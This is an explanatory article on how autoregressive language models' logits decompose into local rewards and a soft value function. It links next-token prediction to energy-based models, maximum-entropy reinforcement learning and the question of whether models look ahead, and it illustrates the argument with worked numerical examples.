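# The soft value function in autoregressive language models, and whether it lets them look ahead

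## Next-token models and the question of looking ahead

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. Most models in use today are autoregressive, meaning that they write one piece at a time and the probability they give a sequence is the product of each piece's probability given the pieces before it. The score of each candidate next piece can be split exactly into a local score and a "soft value", a single number that sums over every way the text could continue, so these models may be less short-sighted than writing one piece at a time makes them seem. Researchers disagree about how much follows from this algebra, and in particular about whether trained models do anything that should be called planning.

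### Tokens, logits and the chain rule

The pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbours. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab. Replacing it with a new symbol d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On large collections of English web text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

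The text that the model has in front of it at any moment, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, is the prefix, written s. For every token a in the vocabulary the network computes a logit q(s,a), a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into the next-token distribution π by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s,a)) / Σ exp(q(s,b)), where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary.

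Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the arithmetic with a four-word vocabulary. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", their example logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, because adding the same constant to all four multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

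To get from single tokens to whole texts one needs the chain rule of probability: the probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), works this through for "i want english food", with probabilities estimated from a corpus of 9,332 questions that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley:

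0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 0.000031

The factors are the probabilities that a sentence starts with "i", that "want" follows "i", that "english" follows "want", that "food" follows "english", and that the sentence stops after "food". This is a bigram model, which looks back only one word. In a large language model, every factor depends on the entire prefix. The last factor is needed because without an end symbol, the probabilities of all sentences of any given length would sum to one, and there would be no single distribution over sentences of all lengths. Programs store and add the logarithms of these probabilities, because long products of small probabilities soon become too small for a computer to represent. The logarithm of the product above is about −10.4.

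### Training and sampling

Engineers train these networks on existing text. At each position, the network receives the preceding tokens from the text and outputs a distribution over the next one. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next in the text. If the text in the four-word example continued with "all", the loss would be −log 0.44, or about 0.82. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

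This arrangement is called teacher forcing. During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, not from its own output. Suppose the model is given "So long and" and rates "farewell" far above "thanks", the true next token. The loss penalizes the low probability on "thanks", and the model then predicts the following token from "So long and thanks", even though it favored "farewell".

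When the trained model is used, there is no true text to supply, so the program draws a token at random according to π, appends it to the prefix, and runs the network again on the longer prefix. It repeats this until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. Dividing the logits by a temperature β before the softmax makes the draw more random when β is above 1 and less random when β is below 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to always taking the most likely token.

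Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on separating these two phases because a familiar complaint about next-token models concerns only the second. If each sampled token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.87, and every later token then builds on the error. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and cannot be corrected. Miranda (2026), in the draft post *Why Energy-Based Models?*, advises treating the argument as motivation, not as a theorem. In any case, the complaint is about carrying out a plan, since a model could identify the right token for a good plan at every step and still occasionally sample a wrong one.

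### Scoring whole sequences instead

There is another way to define a probability for a text, which is to judge the text once it is complete. An energy-based model gives each finished sequence y a single score R(y), higher for better, and converts the scores into probabilities by the same recipe as the softmax, except that the competitors are now whole sequences:

p(y) = exp(R(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(y′)) over every possible sequence y′.

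The denominator Z is the partition function. The terms "partition function" and "energy" come from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable, so R is the negative of the energy.

For example, suppose the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" has only four possible endings, with invented scores: 2 for "an accountant", 1 for "a bookkeeper", and −3 each for the ungrammatical "a accountant" and "an bookkeeper". The exponentials of these scores sum to about 10.2, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27, 0.005 and 0.005. The function scores each article and noun together, so it can penalize mismatched pairs without foresight.

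Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and texts of exactly 100 tokens, it has 10,000¹⁰⁰ terms, or 10⁴⁰⁰. In general, the number of terms is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power T, where T is the maximum length. An autoregressive model normalises over one token slot at a time, so a 100-token text needs only 100 sums of ten thousand terms, a million terms in all. Each next-token distribution already sums to one, so their product does too, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes, and there is no need to compute a sum over whole texts.

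Sampling from an energy-based model is difficult for the same reason. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the algebra mentioned at the start, describes the standard workaround, Markov chain Monte Carlo. These methods start with a sequence and revise it repeatedly until, in the long run, the results follow the right distribution. They are hard to run in parallel, and practitioners always stop them before they reach that point. Some tasks do not require Z. For example, to decide which of two texts is better, one only needs to compare R for each.

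The advantage of energy-based models is that the score can depend on anything in the text, in any order. Miranda's example is the kernel of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The kernel takes a complete candidate proof and returns valid or invalid, which amounts to an energy of zero or infinity. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) draws a parallel with linguistics, where in the 1990s Optimality Theory replaced elaborate step-by-step procedures for deriving a word or sentence with direct statements of what makes the finished form good. On this view, the procedures had existed only to reach those good forms.

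### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward, provides the terms for connecting the two kinds of model. Its basic object is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

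Text generation fits this framework fairly naturally. The state is the prefix s, which at the start is just the prompt, and the action is the next token a. The next-token distribution π(a | s) is what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The process is Markov even when a pronoun refers back three pages, because the state contains all three pages.

The transition is deterministic, since appending "an" to a prefix always yields that prefix with "an" on the end. Each step makes the prefix longer, so no state recurs within a text, and each state has only one possible history. These properties, which most reinforcement learning problems lack, mean that the possible texts form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each path down the tree ends at an end-of-sequence token after at most T steps.

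As for reward, there are two conventions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) pays nothing until the end-of-sequence token and then pays the reward of the whole text at once. This suits cases in which someone can judge only the finished product, such as a proof that goes to a checker or an answer that a person rates. Blondel and colleagues instead credit each token with a local reward r(s,a) when the model adds it, and let the reward of the whole text be the sum:

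R(y) = r(s₁,a₁) + r(s₂,a₂) + … + r(sₙ,aₙ)

This loses no generality. If a score R does not split naturally into local rewards, we can assign all of it to the last local reward and set the others to zero, as in the first convention.

Describing text generation in this way does not require the model to be trained by reinforcement learning. A network trained only by teacher forcing on web text also has a policy, even though it never received a reward, and the equivalence that Blondel and colleagues prove can be used to compute, from the network's logits, a set of rewards for which its policy would be the right one. The decision-process view also shows why late rewards make it difficult to judge early tokens. An early token's local reward may be zero, and whether the token was a good choice then depends entirely on which endings it leaves open.

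### Early tokens that depend on later ones

For a long time, the natural assumption was that next-token models don't look ahead. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* attributes the weak long-range coherence of generated text to "the greedy selection of one token at a time without lookahead". Bachmann and Nagarajan report a similar, common worry that a next-token predictor can at best improvise well, while people imagine, weigh and revise a plan before acting on it.

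This seems hard to reconcile with the output of current models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) observes that these models write one token at a time yet routinely produce text that needs coherence over long stretches. The early words of a rhyming couplet's second line have to lead to a word that rhymes. A proof may define a quantity whose purpose becomes clear only twenty lines later, and a program often imports a library at the top for a function it calls near the bottom. In each case, the model produces early tokens that make sense only in light of later ones it has not yet written.

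The English indefinite article is a simple example of a word that depends on what comes after it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a writer must choose "a" or "an", and the correct choice depends on the sound of a word not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use sentences like this in their experiments, where the expected continuation is "an accountant". In another of their examples, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should be followed by "is" because the number to come is 1. They also use a Spanish sentence about the sea animal with eight tentacles, which needs the masculine article "el" because the noun that follows is "pulpo" (octopus).

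In the four-ending illustration, the whole-sequence scorer gave the two endings that begin with "an" a combined probability of about 0.73. To match it, an autoregressive model must give "an" the same probability straight after "is", before there is any noun to agree with. The chain rule guarantees that matching next-token probabilities exist for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this argument the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, and they add that it concerns only what such a model can express. It doesn't show whether training finds the right distribution, or how a network would compute it internally.

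Many systems now write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning contains a plan, anyone can read it. A plan is harder to detect in the single step from prefix to next token, because it would have to exist in the network's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits.

"Looking ahead" can mean two things in that single step. Lookahead in the output means the next-token probabilities correctly reflect what can follow, even if they come from an enormous lookup table. Lookahead in the computation means the network internally represents later tokens or outcomes and uses them to choose the current token.

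## What a soft value function is

To judge an early token by the endings it leaves open, reinforcement learning uses a value function, which gives each state a number for the reward still to come. In the ordinary version, the value of a prefix is the largest total reward that any continuation of it can still earn. The best continuation consists of some next token followed by the best continuation after that, so the value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

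V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + V(sa)]

Here sa is the prefix s with the token a appended, and V is zero once the text has ended. A policy built on this equation always picks the token with the largest r(s,a) + V(sa). If one continuation has a total reward of 5 and another has 4.99, the policy never produces the second, so it poorly describes a language model that samples from many acceptable continuations.

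### From a maximum to a log-sum-exp

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective so that the best policy is a random one. At every step the policy earns the local reward plus a bonus equal to the entropy of its next-token distribution:

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest, at log n, when n tokens share the probability equally.

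To find the best trade-off between reward and entropy, start at the last token of a text, where nothing follows and q(s,a) is just the local reward r(s,a). The policy should maximise

Σ π(a | s) [q(s,a) − log π(a | s)]

Now let V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s,a)) and π*(a | s) = exp(q(s,a) − V(s)). Subtracting V(s) inside the exponential amounts to dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so π* is the softmax of the scores. Since q(s,a) = V(s) + log π*(a | s), the quantity to maximise becomes

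V(s) − Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π*(a | s)]

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the best policy is π*, and V(s) is the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect. The log-sum-exp is therefore still a maximum, but of reward plus entropy over all distributions, while the ordinary equation maximizes reward over all tokens.

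Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, carries this argument backward one step at a time. At the second-to-last token, the most that the policy can collect after choosing a is V(sa), so a is worth r(s,a) + V(sa) in total, and the same rearrangement applies. This gives three equations that hold at every prefix:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa)

V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s,a))

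π(a | s) = exp(q(s,a) − V(s))

The first two together are the soft Bellman equation, and V is the soft value function.

Exponentiating the equations gives exp V(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a)) × exp V(sa). We can expand exp V(sa) in the same way, one token at a time, until the end of the text. The result is a sum over every complete continuation of s, in which each continuation contributes the exponential of its total reward from s onward. This sum is a partition function restricted to the continuations of s, and V(s) is its logarithm.

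In most reinforcement learning problems a state can recur, so the soft Bellman equation has V on both sides and must be solved by repeated approximation. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that these updates converge when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In text, no prefix recurs, as Blondel and colleagues note, so a single pass from the ends of the texts back to the prompt gives the exact, unique solution without discounting later rewards.

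### A two-token example

Suppose a text has exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The first token's local reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the first token is A, the second token's reward is −2 whether it is A or B. If the first token is B, the second token's reward is 2 for A and 0 for B.

The calculation starts from the second token. If the first token is A, the soft value is log(exp(−2) + exp(−2)) = −1.307. This is the unavoidable −2 plus 0.693, the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. If the first token is B, the soft value is log(exp(2) + exp(0)) = 2.127.

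For the first token, q(start, A) = 1 − 1.307 = −0.307 and q(start, B) = 0 + 2.127 = 2.127. The soft value of the start is the log-sum-exp of these two numbers, which is 2.211. The probability that the first token is A is exp(−0.307 − 2.211), or 0.08. A policy based only on the local rewards of 1 and 0 would give A a probability of 0.73.

Scoring whole texts gives the same answer. The four texts AA, AB, BA and BB have total rewards of −1, −1, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 9.12, and the logarithm of that sum is 2.211. The two texts that begin with A account for 0.74 of the 9.12, which is again 8 percent.

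### Temperature

The entropy bonus so far has a weight of one. Multiplying it by a temperature β changes the equations to

V(s) = β log Σ exp(q(s,a)/β) and π(a | s) = exp((q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

while q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa) stays as it was. As Levine remarks, this adds no generality, because dividing every reward by β and leaving the bonus alone would produce the same policy. It does make the link with the ordinary Bellman equation easy to see. With n possible tokens, the sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and at most n times its largest term. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β puts V(s) somewhere between the largest q(s,a) and the largest q(s,a) plus β log n. As β goes to zero the gap closes, and the log-sum-exp becomes the hard maximum.

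In the two-token example, the numbers change with temperature as follows.

| β | V after A | V after B | V at the start | Probability that the first token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.614 | 2.627 | 3.191 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.307 | 2.127 | 2.211 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.653 | 2.009 | 2.012 | 0.005 |
| limit as β goes to 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom row is the solution of the ordinary Bellman equation. At very high temperatures the rewards stop mattering, so all four texts become equally likely and the first token is A half the time.

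### Counting options

Soft values depend on how many good continuations there are as well as on how good each one is. Suppose one token leads to ten continuations, each worth 0, and another leads to a single continuation worth 2. An ordinary value function assigns 0 to the first token and 2 to the second. At β = 1, the soft value is log 10, or 2.30, after the first token and 2 after the second, so the first token is more likely, with a probability of 0.58 against 0.42.

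The 2.30 is all entropy, since the ten continuations earn no reward. The policy gets this entropy only if it chooses a token that leaves it a free choice later. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that this distinguishes the maximum-entropy objective from cruder rules, which randomise the current action regardless of how much choice will remain afterwards. One such rule gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of the highest reward it can lead to, and would choose the token with ten continuations only 12 percent of the time.

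Whether counting options is desirable depends on the purpose. If the aim is to reproduce a distribution over texts, ten continuations that are each fairly likely should make their shared first token likely. If the aim is to find the single best text, counting options can favor the wrong first token. The continuation worth 2 is the most probable of the eleven texts, at 0.42 against less than 0.06 for each of the others, but it begins with the less probable first token.

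Lowering β in the soft Bellman equation eventually reverses the preference. The token with ten continuations has a soft value of β log 10, which falls below 2 once β is under about 0.87. Lowering the sampling temperature of a finished model doesn't reverse the preference, because it only enlarges the existing differences between the logits, and the soft values in those logits still include the bonus for extra continuations at the old β. With the logits computed at β = 1, sampling at a temperature near zero would pick the token worth 2.30 nearly every time and get a reward of 0.

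The question of counting options arose early, in a study of taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to infer from drivers' routes what the drivers cared about, such as speed, road type or avoiding left turns. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Many different rewards can explain the same routes, and many distributions over routes match the same average mix of roads and turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy because it assumes nothing beyond what the data require. In a road network, where a given turn always leads to the same road, a route's probability under that distribution is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

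They illustrate it with three equally good routes from one point to another. One road out of the starting point leads to a single route, and the other forks later into two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses each turn according to the best route still available gives the two roads equal probability at the start, so the route without a fork gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The forking road's soft value is log 2 higher than the other's, which raises its probability to two thirds.

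Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on 7,403 trips from a dataset covering more than 100,000 miles of driving around Pittsburgh. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.3 percent for the turn-by-turn model. The average log probability of a trip was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the turn-by-turn model, so the maximum-entropy model gave a typical real trip nearly three times the probability. Option counting therefore mattered more for modeling the whole distribution than for predicting the single most likely route, although each model also learned its own road costs, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of option counting.

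The procedure they used to compute these probabilities is the soft Bellman equation written without logarithms. It starts at the destination and works backward, storing a partition function for every road segment. The network had over 300,000 segments, but a vast number of routes share each one, so a backward pass takes little compute. In text, by contrast, different prefixes never merge, so a backward pass would have to visit every prefix.

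### Measuring from a reference model

Engineers who train a language model on rewards usually start from an existing model, called the reference model π_ref, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. The objective is then reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new policy from π_ref, instead of reward plus β times entropy.

No new derivation is necessary. The KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus together with an extra local reward of β log π_ref(a | s) for each token. If we put that extra reward into the soft Bellman equation but keep it out of q, the equations become

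V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(q(s,a)/β)

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Following the recursion to the end of the text, the reference probabilities multiply into the probability that the reference model would write that whole continuation. The sum over continuations has turned into an average. When the only reward is R, which arrives at the end of the text,

V(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)]

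where E is the expected value over the texts that the reference model produces when it continues from s.

Suppose the reference model completes a correct proof from a given prefix once in a thousand attempts, and R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.001. The soft value is 0.0017 at β = 1, 0.31 at β = 0.1, and 0.93 at β = 0.01. As β grows, the soft value approaches the average reward under the reference model, and as β shrinks, it approaches the highest reward the reference model has any chance of reaching.

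The soft value is 0.31, far above the reference model's 0.001 chance of a correct proof, because it accounts for how a policy can change which tokens come next. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises that chance to about 0.96. The penalty for moving that far from the reference model is about 0.64, and subtracting it leaves about 0.31.

A reference model weights continuations by their probability, so having more of them no longer raises the soft value by itself. In the earlier example, one candidate first token leads to ten continuations worth 0, and the other leads to a single continuation worth 2. Suppose the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability and spreads its choice evenly over the ten continuations. The average of exp(R) after the first candidate is then 1, so its soft value is 0 instead of 2.30. The soft value after the second is still 2, and the policy picks that token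 88 percent of the time at β = 1.

The idea of penalising departures from default behaviour predates large language models. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov (2006) considered a system that moves at random among a finite set of states, and a controller that can change the probabilities of those moves but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the default probabilities. He minimised penalties rather than maximising rewards, so his v is the negative of a soft value. With the KL penalty, the minimum in the Bellman equation has a closed-form solution, and substituting z = exp(−v) makes the equation linear. At each state, z equals exp(−q), where q is that state's own penalty, times the average of z over the next states, weighted by their default probabilities. Todorov (2014) named z the "desirability function" in lecture slides. The best controller makes each move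 with a probability proportional to its default probability times the desirability of the next state, which is the reference-model policy above with states in place of prefixes.

Todorov also used the zero-temperature limit to find shortest paths on a grid. He added a fixed cost for each step to the control cost, then divided the resulting v by the step cost to estimate path length. With a step cost of 1, the estimates were too large, though almost perfectly correlated with the true lengths. Raising the step cost to 50 has the same effect as a low temperature, because the step costs become much larger than the KL term. The estimates then matched the true lengths exactly after rounding down.

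### Soft values as probabilities of success

Soft values also arise in a probability problem that seems to involve no decisions. In this version of the two-token example, a fair coin chooses each token, and each token must then pass a test, with probability equal to the exponential of its reward. Probabilities can't exceed one, so we first subtract 1 from both first-token rewards and 2 from all the second-token rewards. This lowers every text's total reward by the same amount, so the policy doesn't change.

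A first A now always passes, and a first B passes with probability 0.368. After A, either second token passes with probability 0.018. After B, a second A always passes and a second B passes with probability 0.135, so a coin-flipped token passes 0.568 of the time. Suppose we generate a huge number of texts this way and keep only those in which both tokens pass. The share of the survivors that begin with A is

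0.018 / (0.018 + 0.368 × 0.568) ≈ 0.08

which is the probability that the soft Bellman equation gave.

The numbers 0.018 and 0.568 are what Levine calls backward messages, the probabilities that everything from a given state onward will pass. Algorithms for hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence of states from noisy observations, use the same kind of message. The soft value is the logarithm of the message, up to a constant that comes from the coin flips and the shifted rewards. The maximum-entropy policy is then the random writer's distribution conditioned on future success. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a practical benefit of this view is that finding a policy from rewards and finding rewards from behaviour become two questions about one probability model, so approximate inference methods can be used for both.

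The correspondence is exact only when actions have certain results. Levine shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.01 to a state worth 10, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Conditioning on success gives this gamble a value of log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(10)), or about 5.4, when its expected value is 0.1. The calculation treats good luck as something the policy could bring about, so a policy that relied on it would take terrible risks. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already found a recursion without this fault. It takes the plain expected value over what the environment might do, and the log-sum-exp only over what the agent might do. They observed that putting a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp gives back Bellman's standard algorithm. (Confusingly, they call the log-sum-exp itself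 "softmax".)

Haarnoja and colleagues applied this form of the recursion to deep reinforcement learning. They trained neural networks to estimate soft values for simulated swimming and walking robots, whose actions are continuous, so their values can't be listed in a table. They described the resulting policy as an energy-based model over single actions, with q/β as the negative energy and V/β as the log partition function.

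In text generation, the environment only appends the chosen token, so the two recursions are the same. The reference-model formula takes the logarithm of an average exponential, as the faulty calculation for the gamble does, but it averages over the reference model's token choices. The new policy can change the probabilities of those choices, and the KL penalty lowers its objective when it does.

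## Why every next-token model has a soft value function

So far, we have derived logits from rewards. A network trained on web text has logits but no rewards, yet it still has a soft value function. Blondel and colleagues show this using only the chain rule of probability, in a paper that came out in December 2025 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

### Summing out the last token

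The chain rule builds the probability of a whole text from next-token probabilities. We can also recover the next-token probabilities from the probabilities of whole texts, starting with the last token. For texts of T tokens, adding up the probabilities of every text that shares the same first T − 1 tokens gives the probability of those T − 1 tokens. Dividing a full text's probability by this sum gives the probability of its last token given the rest. We then sum over the next-to-last token, divide again, and continue until we reach the prompt.

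In the two-token example, the partition function is 9.125, and the texts AA, AB, BA and BB have probabilities 0.040, 0.040, 0.810 and 0.110. Summing over the second token gives first-token probabilities of 0.081 for A and 0.919 for B. If the first token is B, the second is A with probability 0.810/0.919, or 0.881. Multiplying this by 0.919 returns the original 0.810, because the probability of the first token cancels. In longer texts, all the intermediate probabilities also cancel. Therefore, as long as no text has probability zero, every distribution over texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions.

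Nothing in this procedure involves rewards. They enter when we apply it to an energy-based model whose score is a sum of local rewards. Suppose every text has exactly T tokens, and let s₁ be the prompt and sₜ the prefix just before token aₜ. Then

p(a₁ … a_T) = exp(r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_T,a_T)) / Z

Only the last reward depends on the last token. Summing over that token replaces exp(r(s_T,a_T)) with the sum of exp(r(s_T,a)) over the vocabulary, and the logarithm of this sum is V(s_T). The probability of the first T − 1 tokens is therefore

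p(a₁ … a_{T−1}) = exp(r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)) / Z

Dividing the first line by the second cancels Z and all the earlier rewards, which leaves

π(a_T | s_T) = exp(r(s_T,a_T) − V(s_T))

The second line has the same form as the first, except that it is one token shorter and its last reward has V(s_T) added. Since s_T is s_{T−1} with a_{T−1} on the end, the next sum works the same way, with r(s,a) + V(sa) in place of r(s,a). If we define q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa), we get the soft Bellman equation.

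Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning derives the same equation by finding the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. Here the soft value comes from summing over a token that the model hasn't written yet, without maximising anything. The cancellation also explains why rewards already earned don't affect the next token. They multiply the probability of every candidate by the same factor, so only the local reward and the value of what follows affect the choice.

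### The two mappings

Real texts vary in length, and each ends with an end-of-sequence token, after which no reward can follow. The mapping from rewards to logits is therefore

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa), or just q(s,a) = r(s,a) if a is the end-of-sequence token.

The choice between "a" and "an" shows what the added term does. In the earlier example, the endings of "Someone who handles financial records is" have scores of 2 for "an accountant", 1 for "a bookkeeper" and −3 for each of the two ungrammatical ones. If the whole score is assigned to the end-of-sequence token, the articles and nouns have local rewards of zero, so each article's logit equals the soft value after it. That value is log(exp(2) + exp(−3)), or 2.01, after "an" and log(exp(1) + exp(−3)), or 1.02, after "a". These logits give "an" a probability of 0.73, which matches the whole-sequence scorer.

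Solving the same equation for r gives the mapping from logits to rewards:

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(sa), or just r(s,a) = q(s,a) if a is the end-of-sequence token.

V(sa) is the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position, which is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Any network that turns logits into probabilities computes this denominator, so it has a soft value for every prefix. In the four-word example, the exponentiated logits after "So long and thanks for" add up to 7.5, so the soft value of that prefix is log 7.5, or 2.01. If the network had given "for" a logit of 3 one position earlier, the local reward of "for" would be 3 − 2.01, or 0.99.

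### The equivalence and its proof

Blondel and colleagues state in a proposition that if q and r are related by these mappings, the autoregressive model with logits q and the energy-based model with local rewards r give every text the same probability. Under the same condition, the soft value of the prompt equals the logarithm of the energy-based model's partition function.

The proof is short. Under the autoregressive model, the log probability of a text is the sum of q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) over its tokens. Now move each soft value one place to the left, so that V(s₂) is subtracted from the first token's logit, V(s₃) from the second's, and so on. Each logit then becomes a local reward, and the only soft value left over is that of the prompt:

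log p(y) = R(y) − V(s₁)

The autoregressive probabilities of all texts sum to one, so exp(V(s₁)) must equal the sum of exp(R(y)) over all texts, which is Z.

In the two-token example, the text BA has logits 2.127 and 2, and the soft values at its two positions are 2.211 and 2.127. The sum of the logits minus the sum of the soft values is −0.211. The energy-based model gives the same result, since the text's total reward of 2 minus the first soft value of 2.211 is also −0.211. The probability of BA is therefore exp(−0.211), or about 0.81, under both models.

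The last step of the proof requires the probabilities to sum to one, which an autoregressive model doesn't guarantee. If the model can keep writing forever, some of its probability may belong to texts that never end. Blondel and colleagues rule this out with a maximum length T. At position T, they set the logit of the end-of-sequence token to 0 and every other logit to minus infinity, which forces the text to stop.

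Each mapping undoes the other, so the correspondence between r and q is one-to-one. But different r can give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix changes q without changing any probability. In the two-token example, adding 5 to both logits after B raises the soft value of B from 2.127 to 7.127, so the local reward of a first B falls from 0 to −5. For the second token, the local reward of A rises from 2 to 7 and that of B from 0 to 5. The total reward is still 2 for BA and 0 for BB.

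We could use the log probabilities as logits. Every softmax denominator would then be 1, every soft value would be 0, and each token's local reward would be its log probability. A model's probabilities therefore determine the reward of each whole text, up to one constant per prompt, but not how each logit splits into local reward and soft value. To determine that split, we need either the network's actual logits or a rule for dividing up the reward, such as assigning all of it at the end of the text.

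We can also compute the probability of any prefix from how the soft value of the prompt changes with the local rewards. If we raise r(s,a) by a small amount, V(s₁) rises by about that amount times the probability that the text begins with sa, so the change barely affects the prompt's value if the model rarely writes that prefix. In the two-token example, A has a probability of 0.08 as the first token, so raising its local reward from 1 to 1.1 raises the soft value of the start by about 0.008.

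### What each direction costs

Computing rewards from logits takes little computation. In a finished text, all the prefixes are already known, so today's language models can process them at once. Each local reward then takes one subtraction between neighbouring positions, and the subtractions can run in parallel. The amount of computation is proportional to the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, the same as for normalising the next-token probabilities.

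Converting rewards to logits is hard because the logits at the prompt depend on the soft value of every one-token continuation, each of which depends on the soft values of its own continuations, and so on to the end. The calculation has to run from the last token to the first and cover as many texts as the partition function does, so Blondel and colleagues call the explicit conversion intractable.

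Scoring a text requires only the local rewards at the prefixes of that text, but choosing its first token requires a probability that depends on every possible continuation. Writing down the local rewards of all possible texts would also take exponentially long, because there are exponentially many prefixes, but scoring one text doesn't require the full table. The theorem therefore specifies which logits would reproduce a given energy-based model, but not how to obtain them.

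### Loops and trees

The backward calculation is at least guaranteed to finish with a single answer, and in general decision problems even that can fail. Suppose a writer can either add the word "very" or stop, and both have a reward of zero. If we treat this as a problem with one state, to which "very" always returns, the soft Bellman equation is

V = log(exp(V) + 1)

Exponentiating both sides gives exp(V) = exp(V) + 1, which has no solution. The writer can repeat the loop any number of times before stopping, so the sum over continuations is infinite.

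Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by discounting. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, the equation becomes V = log(exp(0.9V) + 1). Starting from V = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 0.69, 1.05, 1.28 and so on, settling at 1.80.

But the discounted solution no longer describes the energy-based model. It makes the writer stop with probability 0.16 at every step, so short texts are more likely than long ones, even though every text has the same total reward of zero.

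When the state is the whole prefix, "very" and "very very" are different states, so the loop disappears. If the maximum length is 5, including the end-of-sequence token, there are five possible texts, with zero to four copies of "very". The soft value is 0 after four copies, log 2 after three, log 3 after two, log 4 after one and log 5 at the prompt. The writer stops at once with probability 1/5, after one "very" with probability 1/4, after two with 1/3 and after three with 1/2, and it has to stop after four. Each text therefore has probability 1/5, as it should.

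Because the prefixes form a tree, no guessing is needed. Discounting isn't needed either, because sequences have a maximum length. Without that maximum, the prompt's soft value in this example would be infinite even on a tree.

The tree's weakness is that its branches never merge. In a bigram model, a token's score depends only on the token before it, so all prefixes of the same length that end in the same token can share a soft value. The number of operations in the backward pass is then the length times the square of the vocabulary size, or 10¹⁰ for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of ten thousand, which a computer can manage. If scores depend on the last W tokens, the exponent rises from 2 to W + 1. In modern language models, scores can usually depend on the entire preceding text, so no two prefixes are interchangeable, and Blondel and colleagues treat the unmerged tree as the correct representation.

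### Earlier links between the two kinds of model

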